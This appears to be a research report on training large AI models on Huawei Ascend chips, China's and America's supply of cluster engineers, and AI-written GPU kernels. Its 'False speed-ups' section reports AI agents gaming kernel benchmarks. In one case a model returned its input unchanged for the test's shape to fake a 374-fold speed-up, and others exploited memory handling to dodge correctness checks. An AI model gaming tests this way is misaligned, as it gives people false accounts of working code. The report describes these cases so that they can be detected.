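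Another group soon took on a harder kind of post-training. On 5 June 2026, the Shenzhen government announced that a team had updated all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). The announcement came six weeks after DeepSeek released its preview of V4. Li and colleagues later described the project in *SLAI T-Rex*. Huawei was one of four partners, along with the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute and two other research groups, so this work, too, was not done by outsiders alone.

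### A food-delivery company's 50,000 chips

Meituan, best known for food delivery, carried out the largest run. It released a preview of its LongCat-2.0 model on 24 April 2026, the same day DeepSeek previewed V4. GMT8 Press, citing the business news site Jiemian, reported that insiders put the training cluster at 50,000 to 60,000 Chinese chips.

Meituan released LongCat-2.0 on 30 June and said it had trained the model on more than 50,000 domestic chips, without naming their maker, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls it the largest model fully trained on Chinese-made chips. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active for each token, and was pre-trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*,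 reports no rollbacks or irrecoverable jumps in the loss.

Meituan probably means that training never went so badly wrong that researchers had to return to a much older checkpoint. That would be impressive on young software, because silent data corruption can force such a rollback. The run must still have had failures, since at the failure rate of the Llama 3 run, 50,000 chips would have almost 800 interruptions in 33 days.

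Meituan's methods for dealing with hardware faults are similar to those of Meta and ByteDance. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's own account, lists software that looks for flipped bits in memory, finds faults automatically and routes traffic around broken links. Meituan stress-tests repaired links before using them again. Its kernels are also deterministic, so engineers can repeat a calculation to check the hardware, as Meta's engineers do.

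TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6 trillion parameter LLM* reports that Meituan called memory the main bottleneck, because each chip had much less than the 80 GB of Nvidia's H800. The model includes a table of 135 billion parameters that stores common sequences of tokens, and Meituan had to devise a separate way to divide it among the chips. i-SCOOP's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion parameter models onto Chinese chips* reports that its engineers also wrote their own attention kernels for long documents. These kernels and better overlap between communication and calculation made that part of training over 35% faster than a naive version.

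Meituan already had a team with some practice, so it didn't have to find and train one from nothing for the new chips. It set the team up in 2023, and by September 2025 the team had trained a model with 560 billion parameters on more than 20 trillion tokens within 30 days, according to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025). LongCat-2.0 took about three times as much computation, by the approximation above.

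How much Huawei helped is less clear. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* credits Meituan with raising MFU by a factor of 1.5, to over 30%, and cutting daily failures by more than 70%. Cunningham attributes the same two improvements to Huawei. If both are describing the same run, Huawei's engineers were probably involved in it. The MFU figures imply a starting level of about 20%, close to where Huawei had started with its own mixture-of-experts model a year before. The failure figure is of little use without a starting rate, because failures may still be frequent after a reduction of that size.

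### Which chip it was and how long the run took

Cunningham estimates that the run took about 33 days. With 48 billion active parameters and 35 trillion tokens, it required 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost exactly as much as Pangu Ultra, which used a sixth as many chips. Assuming Ascend 910Bs or similar chips and an MFU of 30%, Cunningham gets 1.7 million accelerator-days, which corresponds to about 60% productive time. Cunningham's full range for productive time is 40% to 75%, over which the run would have taken 27 to 51 days.

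Tabbit's summary says that pre-training took more than a month, but 50,000 such chips at 30% MFU would need only 21 days without interruptions. If MFU was over 30% and the run lasted at least 30 days, at most about 68% of the time was productive. Meta reached 95% to 97% on 32,000 GPUs. The approximation behind the 21-day figure leaves out attention and some other calculations, so Meituan's true share of productive time could be higher, but the run looks less smooth than "no rollbacks" suggests.

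The published totals don't narrow this down much. Meituan's model card gives "millions of accelerator-hours", while i-SCOOP gives millions of accelerator-days, a unit 24 times as large. A month on 50,000 chips is 1.5 million accelerator-days, or 36 million accelerator-hours, so days seem closer to the truth.

The choice of the 910B is also uncertain. Cunningham excludes the newer 910C because it has 128 GB of memory, more than an H800 has. But a 910C consists of two dies (separate pieces of silicon) with 64 GB each, and software can treat each die as a separate device. Li and colleagues count 64 GB per device on the 910C, and Meituan could be doing the same.

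The cluster's layout supports this reading. Meituan's chips were in superpods of up to 48 machines. In the smaller run that Li and colleagues describe, eight servers held 128 devices, or 16 each. If two devices make one 910C, each server has eight 910Cs and 48 servers have 384, the number in Huawei's CloudMatrix384. Tabbit notes that Meituan mentions HCCL, Huawei's communication library, in its acknowledgements, which makes some kind of Ascend very likely. The 910C is therefore at least as plausible as the 910B, though Meituan hasn't confirmed either.

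If Meituan counted each of a 910C's two dies as a device, its 50,000 devices were 25,000 910Cs. Cunningham's estimate would hardly change, because each die has the same peak speed as a 910B. If Meituan had 50,000 910Cs, the cluster was twice as powerful, and a run of more than a month would mean that it used its chips half as efficiently.

Meituan is the only source for most of this, and the chips used to train the model can't be identified from its released weights. Cunningham finds the account technically feasible and internally consistent, and adds that third-party tests put LongCat-2.0 near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the best models.

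### What took months and what took years

Liang told investors that talent shortages pass within two or three years. These runs provide a rough test.

| Reported | Model | Ascend chips | Stage | Who did the engineering | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Pangu Ultra | 8,192 | All | Huawei | Huawei |
| May 2025 | Pangu Ultra MoE | About 6,000 | All | Huawei | Huawei |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek R2 | Unclear | Training, unsuccessful | DeepSeek, with Huawei engineers on site | Unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times |
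| April 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 | Unclear | Part of training | DeepSeek, with software support from Huawei | Huawei and Reuters |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | At least 1,000 | Post-training | Shenzhen institutes and Huawei | The Shenzhen government |
| June 2026 | LongCat-2.0 | Over 50,000, if they were Ascends | All | Meituan, perhaps with Huawei | Meituan |

LongCat's preview came 27 months after iFlytek's first model, which matches Liang's estimate, but seven years after Huawei introduced CANN. The seven-year figure probably exaggerates how slowly people learn to use Ascend, because most companies had little reason to learn while they could buy the better-known Nvidia chips. Blablová and Rahman estimate that China legally received about a million Nvidia GPUs in 2024, while Huawei made 200,000 910Bs.

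DeepSeek is a better test, because it had excellent engineers and we know when it came under pressure to switch to Ascend. Its attempt to train R2 on Ascend had failed by August 2025, at most seven months after it started. It apparently did some of V4's training on Ascend after about 15 months, and it published its own Ascend tools after 20. Cunningham thinks that DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot still keep Nvidia chips for their most important runs, so even then DeepSeek hadn't finished switching. A strong team probably needs about two to three years to learn a new platform while it is still improving.

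Some parts of the work went much faster. The Shenzhen team post-trained a new DeepSeek model within six weeks of its release, unless it had the model earlier, and roughly tripled its speed by July. But that team included Huawei, and its months of tuning came after others had spent years finding bugs in CANN and getting them fixed.

Huawei's own staff appear in almost every case, which suggests that the knowledge had not spread very far by mid-2026. That is bad for an industry in which dozens of companies want to train models at once, but it would matter less in a breakout. A government needs only one very large run, so it could assign to it all the engineers Huawei had been lending to several customers. The R2 failure is a reason for caution, because Huawei's visiting engineers could not rescue a run they had not designed. Putting the people who know the chip on the same team as the people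 who design the model, as with Pangu, seems to have worked better.

Better chips explain little of the progress so far. LongCat-2.0 used either the 910B or the 910C, both of which existed by 2024, and Pangu Ultra had done as much computation by April 2025. If Meituan used 910Cs, connecting them in supernodes helped. Tabbit reports that this layout raised throughput by about 30%. The effect of having more chips is harder to separate from the effect of skill, because engineers could not learn to run a cluster as large as Meituan's until they had access to one. Its 50,000 devices equal a quarter of Huawei's 910B output in 2024. This is consistent with Liang's argument that people learn where there are chips.

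Newer chips should matter more from here on. At the pace Cunningham estimates for LongCat, the hypothetical run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about eleven months. By Cunningham's figures, 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need a little under seven months. The same number of Nvidia GB300s would need about three weeks. Cunningham estimates that one GB300 is worth eight to ten Ascends for frontier training, although Liang's ratio of four is reasonable for serving models. If Cunningham is right, matching Liang's 50,000 GB300s for training would take 400,000 to 500,000 Ascends rather than 200,000, and engineers would have to run a cluster eight to ten times the size of Meituan's.

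Huawei said in September 2026 that it expects its systems to be widely used for training in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools*. That would be about three years after the complaints in the Financial Times. A Chinese breakout that started now would not have to wait until then, because Huawei's engineers and probably Meituan's can already train a model ten times above the MIRI ceiling. Its engineers would need a new period of learning if it moved to the 950 series or to several hundred thousand chips. Microsoft took four months to make its early-life cluster of fewer than 2,100 chips reliable, and a cluster of several hundred thousand would probably take longer.

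## How many of these engineers a run needs and how many each country has

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists about 25 people at OpenAI who built and ran the infrastructure that trained the main GPT-4 model. The model is several generations old, but few laboratories have published their staffing in such detail, and most papers list their authors without stating their roles.

### The GPT-4 team

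OpenAI lists the people who trained the main model separately from those who added vision, the ability to read images. The table shows the groups that did infrastructure engineers' work. "Babysitting" is OpenAI's term for watching a run and dealing with problems.

| Group | Main model | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cluster scaling | 10 | 5 |
| Distributed training infrastructure | 14 | 12 |
| Hardware correctness | 8 | 4 |
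| Different people in these three groups | 25 | 20 |
| Training run babysitting | 24 | 9 |

Several people belong to more than one group, so adding the rows counts them more than once. Of the 20 people on the vision infrastructure, 12 had also worked on the infrastructure for the main model, which makes 33 different people in all. OpenAI later published a list for GPT-4V, the version with vision, with the same numbers for cluster scaling, hardware correctness and babysitting.

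These 25 engineers were 37% of the 68 people OpenAI names for the pre-training of the main model, a group that includes those who prepared the data and designed the model. Ten of the 18 core contributors had titles related to systems, such as "uptime and stability lead" and "hardware correctness lead".

Sixteen of the 24 babysitters also worked on infrastructure, and the other eight came from data, model design or kernels. That mix makes sense because ByteDance's engineers often could not tell at first whether code or hardware had caused a failure. Only one of the ten people who scaled up the cluster was also a babysitter, so getting the cluster to work seems to have been mostly a separate job from watching the run.

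Very few of the people listed are kernel specialists. Philippe Tillet led the work on Triton, the kernel language he created, and is the only person listed for the kernels that handle long texts. Triton let other engineers write kernels without knowing every detail of the chip. This supports the view that mature software reduces the number of specialists a run needs, although OpenAI also relied on the many people at Nvidia who wrote the underlying libraries.

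The total of 33 is too low in that it leaves out Microsoft's staff. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on Microsoft's cloud, and it thanks Microsoft Azure for infrastructure design and management without naming anyone there. A state that built its own cluster would need people to do that work too. The total may be too high in another respect, because OpenAI doesn't say how long anyone worked on the project. Greg Brockman, then the company's president, is listed in two of the three infrastructure groups and in several unrelated ones. The 12 people under "reliability engineering" don't belong in the total, since they kept the finished model available to customers.

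### Why the first run takes more people

In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, interviewed three of the people who had trained GPT-4.5. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a machine-generated summary with quotations, training the model took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. Altman also asked how small a team could train GPT-4 again with what the company now knew. Alex Paino, who had helped lead the work on GPT-4's design and data, estimated five to ten people.

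The two numbers aren't quite comparable, because "hundreds" covers everyone who contributed, including people who collected data or tested the model, while the small team would inherit their work along with OpenAI's clusters and software. If "hundreds" means 200 to 400 people, and infrastructure engineers were again 37% of the total, there were about 75 to 150 infrastructure engineers. That is only a guess, but even 75 is several times the size of the team that Paino thought could repeat GPT-4.

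A large part of the difference was new software. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 with exactly the software it had used for GPT-4. No single cluster had enough chips, so his team had to make several clusters train one model together and change how the system stored and managed the run's state. He said the result was at the edge of what his staff could keep up with, and named fault tolerance as the first requirement for the next tenfold increase.

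According to Deciphr AI, the whole project took about two years, with planning and large test runs starting a year before training. Model designers and systems engineers worked closely together for the last six to nine months before the run, but it still began with many problems unsolved. OpenAI's internal tracker at first showed an expected finishing date about two years away, which moved closer as engineers fixed problems and training sped up.

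One of those problems shows why it is hard to make up for a lack of experience with more engineers. The run crashed occasionally, perhaps once in every hundred or thousand steps, and the team had a list of bugs with apparently different symptoms. They voted on the most likely cause. The actual cause, a mistake in PyTorch's ordinary function for adding numbers, got the fewest votes. It was in a part of the code that most users never reach, and correcting it fixed every bug on the list. Anyone who repeats the run can start with the corrected version without knowing about the bug.

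New hardware also fails more often, and early failures need more human attention. A rough formula gives the number of engineers on duty at any time of day that would keep up with the repairs, counted in eight-hour shifts:

$$\text{shifts per day} = \frac{\text{failures per day} \times \text{share that need a person} \times \text{hours per failure}}{8}$$

The same cluster could need dozens of engineers in its first month and only a handful by its fifth. Microsoft's early-life accelerators had up to 3.5 disruptions a day per thousand chips, which would be 175 a day on a cluster of 50,000. At first, 57% of hardware failures needed a person, and a job took 2.52 hours to recover. If each of those failures occupied one engineer for that long, the cluster would need 31 eight-hour shifts a day, or about 44 people working five days a week. Four months later, only 2% of hardware failures needed a person,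 which would cut the work to about one shift a day if nothing else changed. This calculation counts waiting time as work, and no run could survive 175 interruptions a day without fault tolerance like Meta's.

A run needs a minimum number of engineers no matter how good its software is. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock takes a little over four people working 40 hours each, or five allowing for holidays and illness. Filling a post for each of the four jobs would take 20 people, close to OpenAI's 24 babysitters. Paino's five to ten people would have to leave some nights to automatic alerts or the cloud provider.

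These cases suggest that repeating a run on a cluster that already works takes about 10 to 30 infrastructure and accelerator-software engineers, including the provider's staff. A first run at a much larger scale on familiar chips probably takes 50 to 150. If the chip is also new, the team needs people who can repair its kernels, compiler and communication library, so 100 to 300 seems more likely. These ranges are judgements based on one detailed list and a few remarks, and current staffing figures from a laboratory could easily prove them wrong.

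### Millions of developers

The published supply figures are thousands of times larger. NVIDIA's *Business*, part of the company's annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, reports over 7.5 million developers worldwide using "CUDA and our other software tools", which include software for games, graphics, robots and self-driving cars. NVIDIA's *2026 Highlights* (2026), a brochure from its annual conference, quotes *Forbes* magazine's figure of over 4 million for CUDA alone. Neither document explains who counts as a developer or breaks the total down by country, and many of these developers are Chinese.

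Huawei claims almost the same number for Ascend. A manager in its open-source business said in February 2026 that Ascend had 4 million developers and over 3,000 software partners, according to GMT8 Press' *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026). In September, Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, gave a slightly higher figure, which ITPro's *Huawei reiterates its commitment to open source standards at Connect 2026* (2026) quotes as "over 4.16 developers", evidently omitting the word "million". He also cited 20 million installations and the largest share of China's market for server operating systems, neither of which has much to do with training AI.

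It is therefore unclear whether all 4.16 million developers work with Ascend. An earlier, undated report by Min, on a website about Huawei products, gives 3.5 million for Ascend and Kunpeng, Huawei's line of ordinary server processors, together. Another undated report, by Huawei Update, gives just over 350,000 for Ascend alone. The number of Ascend developers may have grown more than tenfold since then, or Huawei may have started to include people who only use its servers.

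These totals are closer to a count of accounts than a measure of skill. A student who finished an online course may count as much as an engineer who has kept 50,000 chips running. If the totals did measure skill, Ascend would have as many capable programmers as CUDA, which is hard to reconcile with the complaints about CANN and the help its users needed from Huawei.

Huawei's figure for active users is much more useful. In September 2026, Zhu Zhaosheng, a Huawei department head, said that CANN's open-source community had over 5,200 active users a month (东方财富网, *华为：昇腾已跨过生态拐点 有能力有机会构建AI新生态*, 2026). That is about one for every 800 of the 4.16 million. He also said that most of the community's developers now come from outside Huawei and that it adds over 30,000 lines of code a day.

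Even the 5,200 are not all specialists. Some may have only asked a question or reported a bug. Code volume is also a poor measure of skill, especially now that AI systems write much of the code. But people who know CANN well enough to repair it are probably in this group, unless they work on private code.

### Better ways to count

An estimate could start with systems papers on training with more than 10,000 chips, because their authors must have had access to that many. It could count the distinct authors over three years, excluding those at universities. This would still miss many people, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI publish little about their clusters, and technicians who replace cables rarely become authors.

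The change histories of core software libraries are a useful check. For Nvidia, these libraries include NCCL, Triton and the part of PyTorch that coordinates many chips; for Ascend, they include HCCL, torch_npu and MindSpeed-LLM. The histories give a name and a date for each change. A person who has fixed a start-up failure that appears only on thousands of chips has almost certainly used thousands of chips. Counting such people would take judgement, but it would measure experience with runs of that size and show how many of these people work for the chipmaker.

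Job adverts are better evidence of demand than of supply. One advert can fill ten posts or none, and American laboratories often use the title "member of technical staff" for both researchers and network engineers. The most useful adverts are for jobs that require specific experience, such as with NCCL or AscendC, because a post that stays open for months suggests that few people have that experience.

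Pay would be a good sign of scarcity if companies reported it by role. If pay rose faster for cluster engineers than for researchers, that would support the view that the engineers are scarcer. The offers of $100 million or more that Meta reportedly made in 2025 were for AI researchers, and Liang's remark that salaries are a small share of AI companies' spending doesn't distinguish between roles. The remark does suggest that a company short of engineers could afford to pay much more for them, so a lasting shortage would mean that there were too few trained people.

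Completed runs are probably the best proxy for how many of these engineers a country has. Zhu says that developers have pre-trained more than 40 language and multimodal models on Ascend. If these came from 20 organisations, which is a guess, and each had 10 to 30 systems engineers, then 200 to 600 people would have worked on at least one such run. Many of the models were probably small, and Huawei's own staff may have worked on several of them, which would lower the total.

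### The United States

The American supply of these engineers is concentrated in a few companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI train the largest models, and Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia build or operate many of the systems they use. OpenAI put almost all of its effort into GPT-4.5, so even a leading laboratory had few people to spare for a second such project. Smaller companies mostly rent working clusters, and their engineers rarely see how the provider keeps the clusters running.

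Nvidia is not on the list of laboratories, but it is also an important source of these engineers. More than half of its engineers work on software, according to its annual report, and it employs specialists who help customers design and test their systems. A government that wanted to speed up a project could move such people to it, and they would bring experience from many customers' clusters.

The United States also has engineers who know chips other than Nvidia's. Google trains Gemini on TPUs it designed itself, and Anthropic uses TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips as well as Nvidia GPUs. These engineers could not all write fast CUDA kernels right away, because each platform has its own compiler, memory layout and network. But they know how to get an unfamiliar accelerator working at scale, as Chinese engineers have had to learn to do with Ascend. An American breakout could also use several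 kinds of chips without waiting for everyone to learn the same one, for example by training on TPUs and running experiments on GPUs.

Many of these engineers were born abroad, but nobody has published a sound count. OpenAI's list gives names without nationalities, and guessing from surnames would confuse immigrants with their American-born descendants. The figures usually quoted cover AI researchers. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied paper authors at the 2022 NeurIPS conference and found that 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, and 37% in the United States. Conference papers are mostly about models and algorithms, so the share among people who run clusters could be much higher or lower.

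Visa rules affect how fast this supply can grow. Many foreign engineers work on H-1B skilled-worker visas. In September 2025, the Trump administration put a $100,000 charge on new H-1B petitions for workers outside the United States, initially for one year. For 2026, it also changed the annual visa lottery to favour better-paid jobs. A leading laboratory can afford the charge for someone who keeps a billion-dollar cluster running, and the salary it offers would improve that person's odds in the lottery. The rules are a bigger obstacle for new graduates and for the smaller companies where some of them would have learned the work.

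In a breakout, the engineers already in the country would matter more than visas for new ones. A new engineer who needs a year to become useful would miss at least half of a two-year race. The United States risks losing experienced foreign staff, or being unable to use them on a secret project because they lack a security clearance.

### China's engineers on Nvidia chips

China has plenty of people who know CUDA well, as ByteDance's training runs show. The best-known example on the kernel side is DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips. To compensate, DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication and wrote part of the code in PTX, the low-level instructions that CUDA programs are translated into.

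Very few programmers need to work in PTX, because CUDA is usually fast enough. DeepSeek's engineers had to understand how data moved through the chip, the server and the network all at once, and to divide the hardware between calculation and communication. On Ascend, they face the same kind of problem with different instructions. Working under the export limits therefore seems to have trained some of the engineers China needs.

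Engineers from Nvidia have brought similar knowledge to Huawei. Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that former Nvidia engineers were now developing software there, Zuhair reports in *More AI Engineers Are Now Working for Huawei, Says NVIDIA’s Chief Scientist*. Zuhair's source is a Taiwanese newspaper, and the article gives no number. Nvidia also had a reason to emphasise the point, because it was arguing against limits on its sales to China. But a chipmaker doesn't need many such people, because someone who helped design a CUDA library knows which features its users depend on and which early mistakes took years to correct.

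Zuhair also reports that China's share of the world's AI researchers rose from under a third in 2019 to half. This figure doesn't measure the supply of infrastructure engineers either, because a country can produce half of the world's AI researchers and still have few people who have run a cluster of 50,000 chips.

### Training people for Ascend

Huawei has itself tried to increase the supply of engineers. Towson (2026), in *MWC 2026 Takeaway 2*, says that Huawei works with over 100 universities, including Fudan and Nanjing. It donates development boards to them and creates courses with certificates for them. It also invests 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) a year to train people on its platforms from the start of their careers. Towson, a business consultant, discloses that his company has a paid relationship with Huawei and that Huawei covered his travel. The older report by Huawei Update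 already mentioned over 100 universities, so the programme may have deepened more than it has spread to new universities.

Huawei speaks of empowering millions of people. If it trained one million a year, 1 billion yuan would come to 1,000 yuan each, or about $140, which would pay for an online course and perhaps a share of a development board. A student with such a board can learn AscendC, find out how the matrix and vector units work together, and write a fast kernel, but can't use it to learn how a collective communication hangs across 6,000 machines.

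Some graduates will learn that at work. Huawei planned to hire more than 10,000 graduates in its 2025 campaign, which covered over 60 kinds of AI-related jobs, according to *Huawei, Tencent, ByteDance scale up AI hiring to counter US tech blockade* (Li, 2025). Tencent planned 28,000 new positions over three years, including 10,000 interns in 2025, and over 60% of the positions were to involve AI or other technical fields such as cloud infrastructure and game engines. These numbers cover technology hiring in general, so they are no better than the developer totals for counting cluster engineers. But the speciality is so small that a tiny share of these hires would be enough. If 1% of Huawei's graduate hires joined the teams that run its largest clusters, that would be about 100 people a year, roughly as many as a first run might need.

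Engineers have a growing number of clusters to learn on. Huawei (2026) says that customers have installed over 1,000 of its Atlas 900 A3 supernodes, which have up to 384 chips each. Thousands of people may have some experience of operating one, but far fewer have run many together. Meituan's 50,000 devices would fill about 130 of these supernodes, or 65 if Meituan counted each chip as two devices. Huawei now calls 100,000 accelerators the baseline for training leading models, and Towson reports that Huawei's first clusters of about 500,000 were under construction in early 2026. If those are finished on time, many more engineers will gain experience by working on them, but running the clusters will occupy most of those engineers.

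The GPT-4 list gives a hint of how quickly people can learn on the job. The vision team combined 12 people who had worked on the main model's infrastructure with eight who hadn't. If a team can work well with that mix, each large run could increase the number of experienced engineers by two-thirds, so two runs would turn 200 people into about 550. OpenAI had picked the eight newcomers from some of the best engineers in the industry, so a project that trained recent graduates would probably grow more slowly.

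Huawei has also tried to bring outsiders into the development of CANN. It set up a technical steering committee for the software in September 2025, according to Huawei's *Ascend* (2025). A year later, outside developers were the majority in the community, according to Zhu. This is some evidence that the knowledge is spreading beyond Huawei.

China has also tried to keep its experts at home. In early 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States, and *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand over their passports. Such limits make it harder for foreign companies to recruit these people and for Chinese engineers to learn from colleagues abroad, although the engineers can still get much of what they would hear at a conference from papers and open-source code. Both reports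 are about prominent people and one famous company, so they don't show whether, for example, a network engineer at Meituan is free to travel.

### A range for each country

Nobody has published a sound count of the engineers in either country who can run a frontier cluster, so the table gives rough estimates. Each estimate is the likely number of organisations multiplied by an assumed number of specialists in each. Specialists here are people who have done substantial infrastructure or accelerator-software work for training on at least several thousand chips.

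| Group | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, any chip | Eight companies with 100 to 300 each | 800 to 2,400 |
| China, any chip | ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Huawei and Meituan, with 50 to 200 each | 300 to 1,200 |
| China, Ascend | Huawei with 100 to 300, Meituan with 50 to 150, and a few smaller groups with 50 to 150 in total | 200 to 600 |

Most of the people in the last row are also in the row above. The assumed team sizes are the weakest part, because they come from the estimates of what a run needs, and a company may employ more or fewer people than that. The American teams in the table are larger because these companies run more and bigger clusters, and because Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon support other companies' training as well as their own. The range for Ascend matches the one from the 40 models, but both depend on guesses about team size, so the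 match adds little confidence.

If the estimates are about right, the United States could staff several first runs at a new scale at once. China could staff at least two on Nvidia chips, if it had enough chips. On Ascend it could probably staff one, which would take half or more of its experienced engineers if the number needed and the number it has are both near the middle of their estimated ranges. The government would have to take those engineers from Huawei, Meituan and the other companies, whose own training would slow.

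Whether engineers are the main limit depends on how many a run needs and how many a country has. If China had 600 experienced people and a run needed 100, it could start several projects on Ascend and choose the best. If it had 200 and a run needed 300, it would have to retrain CUDA engineers first, which took DeepSeek more than a year. A few specialists could also matter more than the total. OpenAI had one person in charge of uptime, one of hardware correctness and one of networking, and replacing any of them in the middle of a run would have been much harder than finding another developer among 7.5 million.

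## Whether AI systems can do this engineering

A country short of these engineers might be able to give part of their work to AI, as Liang expects. There is good evidence that AI can write kernels that produce correct results. It is harder to write kernels that make a real training run faster, and harder still to find out why 10,000 chips have stopped. An AI system can test a kernel on one chip within minutes and try again if it fails, but repeated trials on a large cluster cost far more.

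### Writing a correct kernel

The best-known test of this skill dates from February 2025. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, gave AI models 250 pieces of PyTorch code and asked for a faster replacement for each. A hundred of the tasks had a single operation, a hundred had a short sequence of operations, and fifty had a complete model. A program ran the old and new code on five random inputs, compared the outputs, and then timed both. The main score was

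$$\text{fast}_1 = \frac{\text{kernels that are correct and faster than PyTorch}}{\text{number of tasks}}$$

OpenAI's o1 scored 10% on single operations, 24% on sequences and 12% on complete models. DeepSeek's R1 scored 12%, 36% and 2%. Many of the kernels didn't run, and many others produced wrong results. Ouyang and colleagues think one reason is that training data contains little CUDA, which makes up only 0.073% of a popular collection of public code. When models received error messages and timings and could revise their code, the best scores rose to 43%, 72% and 18%.

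A year later, models rarely got these tasks wrong. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in May 2026, with five attempts per task and no feedback. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a correct kernel for 99% of the single operations, 99% of the sequences and 96% of the complete models.

*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test. It asked for Triton versions of 210 operations, and each kernel had to work for many combinations of array shape, number format and settings. The table shows the results of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on an Nvidia A100. In the agent column, the model worked through Claude Code, a program that let it run and correct its code for up to 30 minutes per task.

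| Source of the operations | Number | Correct, one attempt | Correct, as an agent | Agent's speed relative to the existing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 110 | 39% | 92% | 0.86 |
| vLLM, a program for serving models | 50 | 20% | 68% | 1.02 |
| cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix library | 50 | 68% | 94% | 0.51 |

The speeds cover only the kernels the agent got right. Its matrix kernels were nearly always correct but ran at about half the speed of Nvidia's own.

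### Making it faster

Zhang and colleagues found the same gap between correctness and speed. On average, GPT-5.5's correct kernels ran at 0.88 times PyTorch's speed, but under the original KernelBench rules they would have scored 1.43 times. Most of the difference comes from a PyTorch setting, left off in the original test, that lets recent Nvidia chips do matrix multiplication in a faster number format. Anyone can turn it on with one line of code. Of GPT-5.5's correct kernels, 28% also used more peak memory than PyTorch. That would be a serious drawback on the Ascend 910C, where the Shenzhen team had already filled most of each chip's 64 GB.

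METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) gives a more favourable result, even though it used older models. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, removed 45 flawed tasks from KernelBench and added 14 harder ones, some of them based on DeepSeek-V3. It then built an agent that ran eight attempts at a time, up to 300 per task. Whenever one finished, the agent started another from an existing version of the code, chosen according to speed. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the agent made the code 1.81 times as fast on average. Taking the best result from any model for each task raised this to 2.01. The original KernelBench results, scored the same way, came to 1.05.

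METR's average speedup can't fall below 1, because METR kept the original code whenever the agent failed to improve it. Zhang and colleagues counted slow kernels at their actual speed. METR's rule is closer to what a state would do in a breakout, since its engineers would run many attempts and discard any kernel slower than the old one. GPT-5.5 is also useful by that rule, since it beat PyTorch on 52% of the single operations and 65% of the sequences, though on only 32% of the complete models.

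However, METR's tasks were easier than the work at a leading laboratory. The agent started from plain PyTorch rather than code that experts had optimised. It used a single H100, so it did not have to handle communication between chips, and none of the tasks involved the backward pass that training needs. METR estimates that a frontier laboratory spends about five engineer-years optimising each new model design for serving. METR's agent could not adapt FlashAttention 2, a widely used attention kernel written by experts, to new requirements.

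### False speed-ups

Claims about AI-written kernels need careful checking, because an agent searching for the shortest measured time may exploit a flaw in the measurement. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced an agent that it said made common operations 10 to 100 times as fast. Outside programmers soon found that one of the agent's kernels was about three times slower than the original. Sakana withdrew the claims and explained that the agent had exploited how the test handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

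METR threw out a result that probably had a similar cause. The test calculates the right answer and then releases the memory that held it. A kernel that allocates the same amount of memory without clearing it may get the old answer, which it can return without calculating anything.

GPT-5.5 found a simpler trick for an operation called ReLU, which changes negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone. All the test's inputs were between 0 and 1, so the correct output was the same as the input. The model's kernel checked whether its input had the shape used in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. It passed with a 374-fold speed-up. Zhang and colleagues now repeat the correctness check with the inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. This kernel fails the last of these checks because it returns negative numbers where it should return zeros.

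Zang and colleagues check for shortcuts without having to guess how they work. They run the program once, replace the generated kernel with an empty one and run it again. If the output is the same, the kernel didn't produce it. Their checks caught 13 shortcuts when models had one attempt per task and 30 when they had five. Very short tests can also mislead, so the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab made the tasks larger in *KernelBench v0.1*. The ReLU task now takes 6.97 milliseconds instead of 0.013.

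In a breakout, a fast kernel that gives wrong results could do more harm than a slow, correct one. If its errors appeared only for unusual inputs, it could damage the model for weeks before anyone noticed, much like a chip that returns wrong numbers. A state that relied on AI-written kernels would still need a few people who could design good tests.

### How AuraKernel works

AuraKernel, the Shenzhen team's agent for Ascend, starts from a kernel that already works and tries to make it faster for the array sizes that a particular training run uses. It begins with the block sizes. *SLAI T-Rex* describes a mathematical model of how long each stage of a kernel takes: two stages of loading, the matrix arithmetic, writing the result and the remaining control work. The team fitted this model to measurements from the chip. Because the stages overlap, the slowest one sets the pace, so AuraKernel looks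 for the tiling $p$ that minimises

$$\max\{T_{\text{load 1}}(p),\ T_{\text{load 2}}(p),\ T_{\text{matrix}}(p),\ T_{\text{write}}(p),\ T_{\text{control}}(p)\}$$

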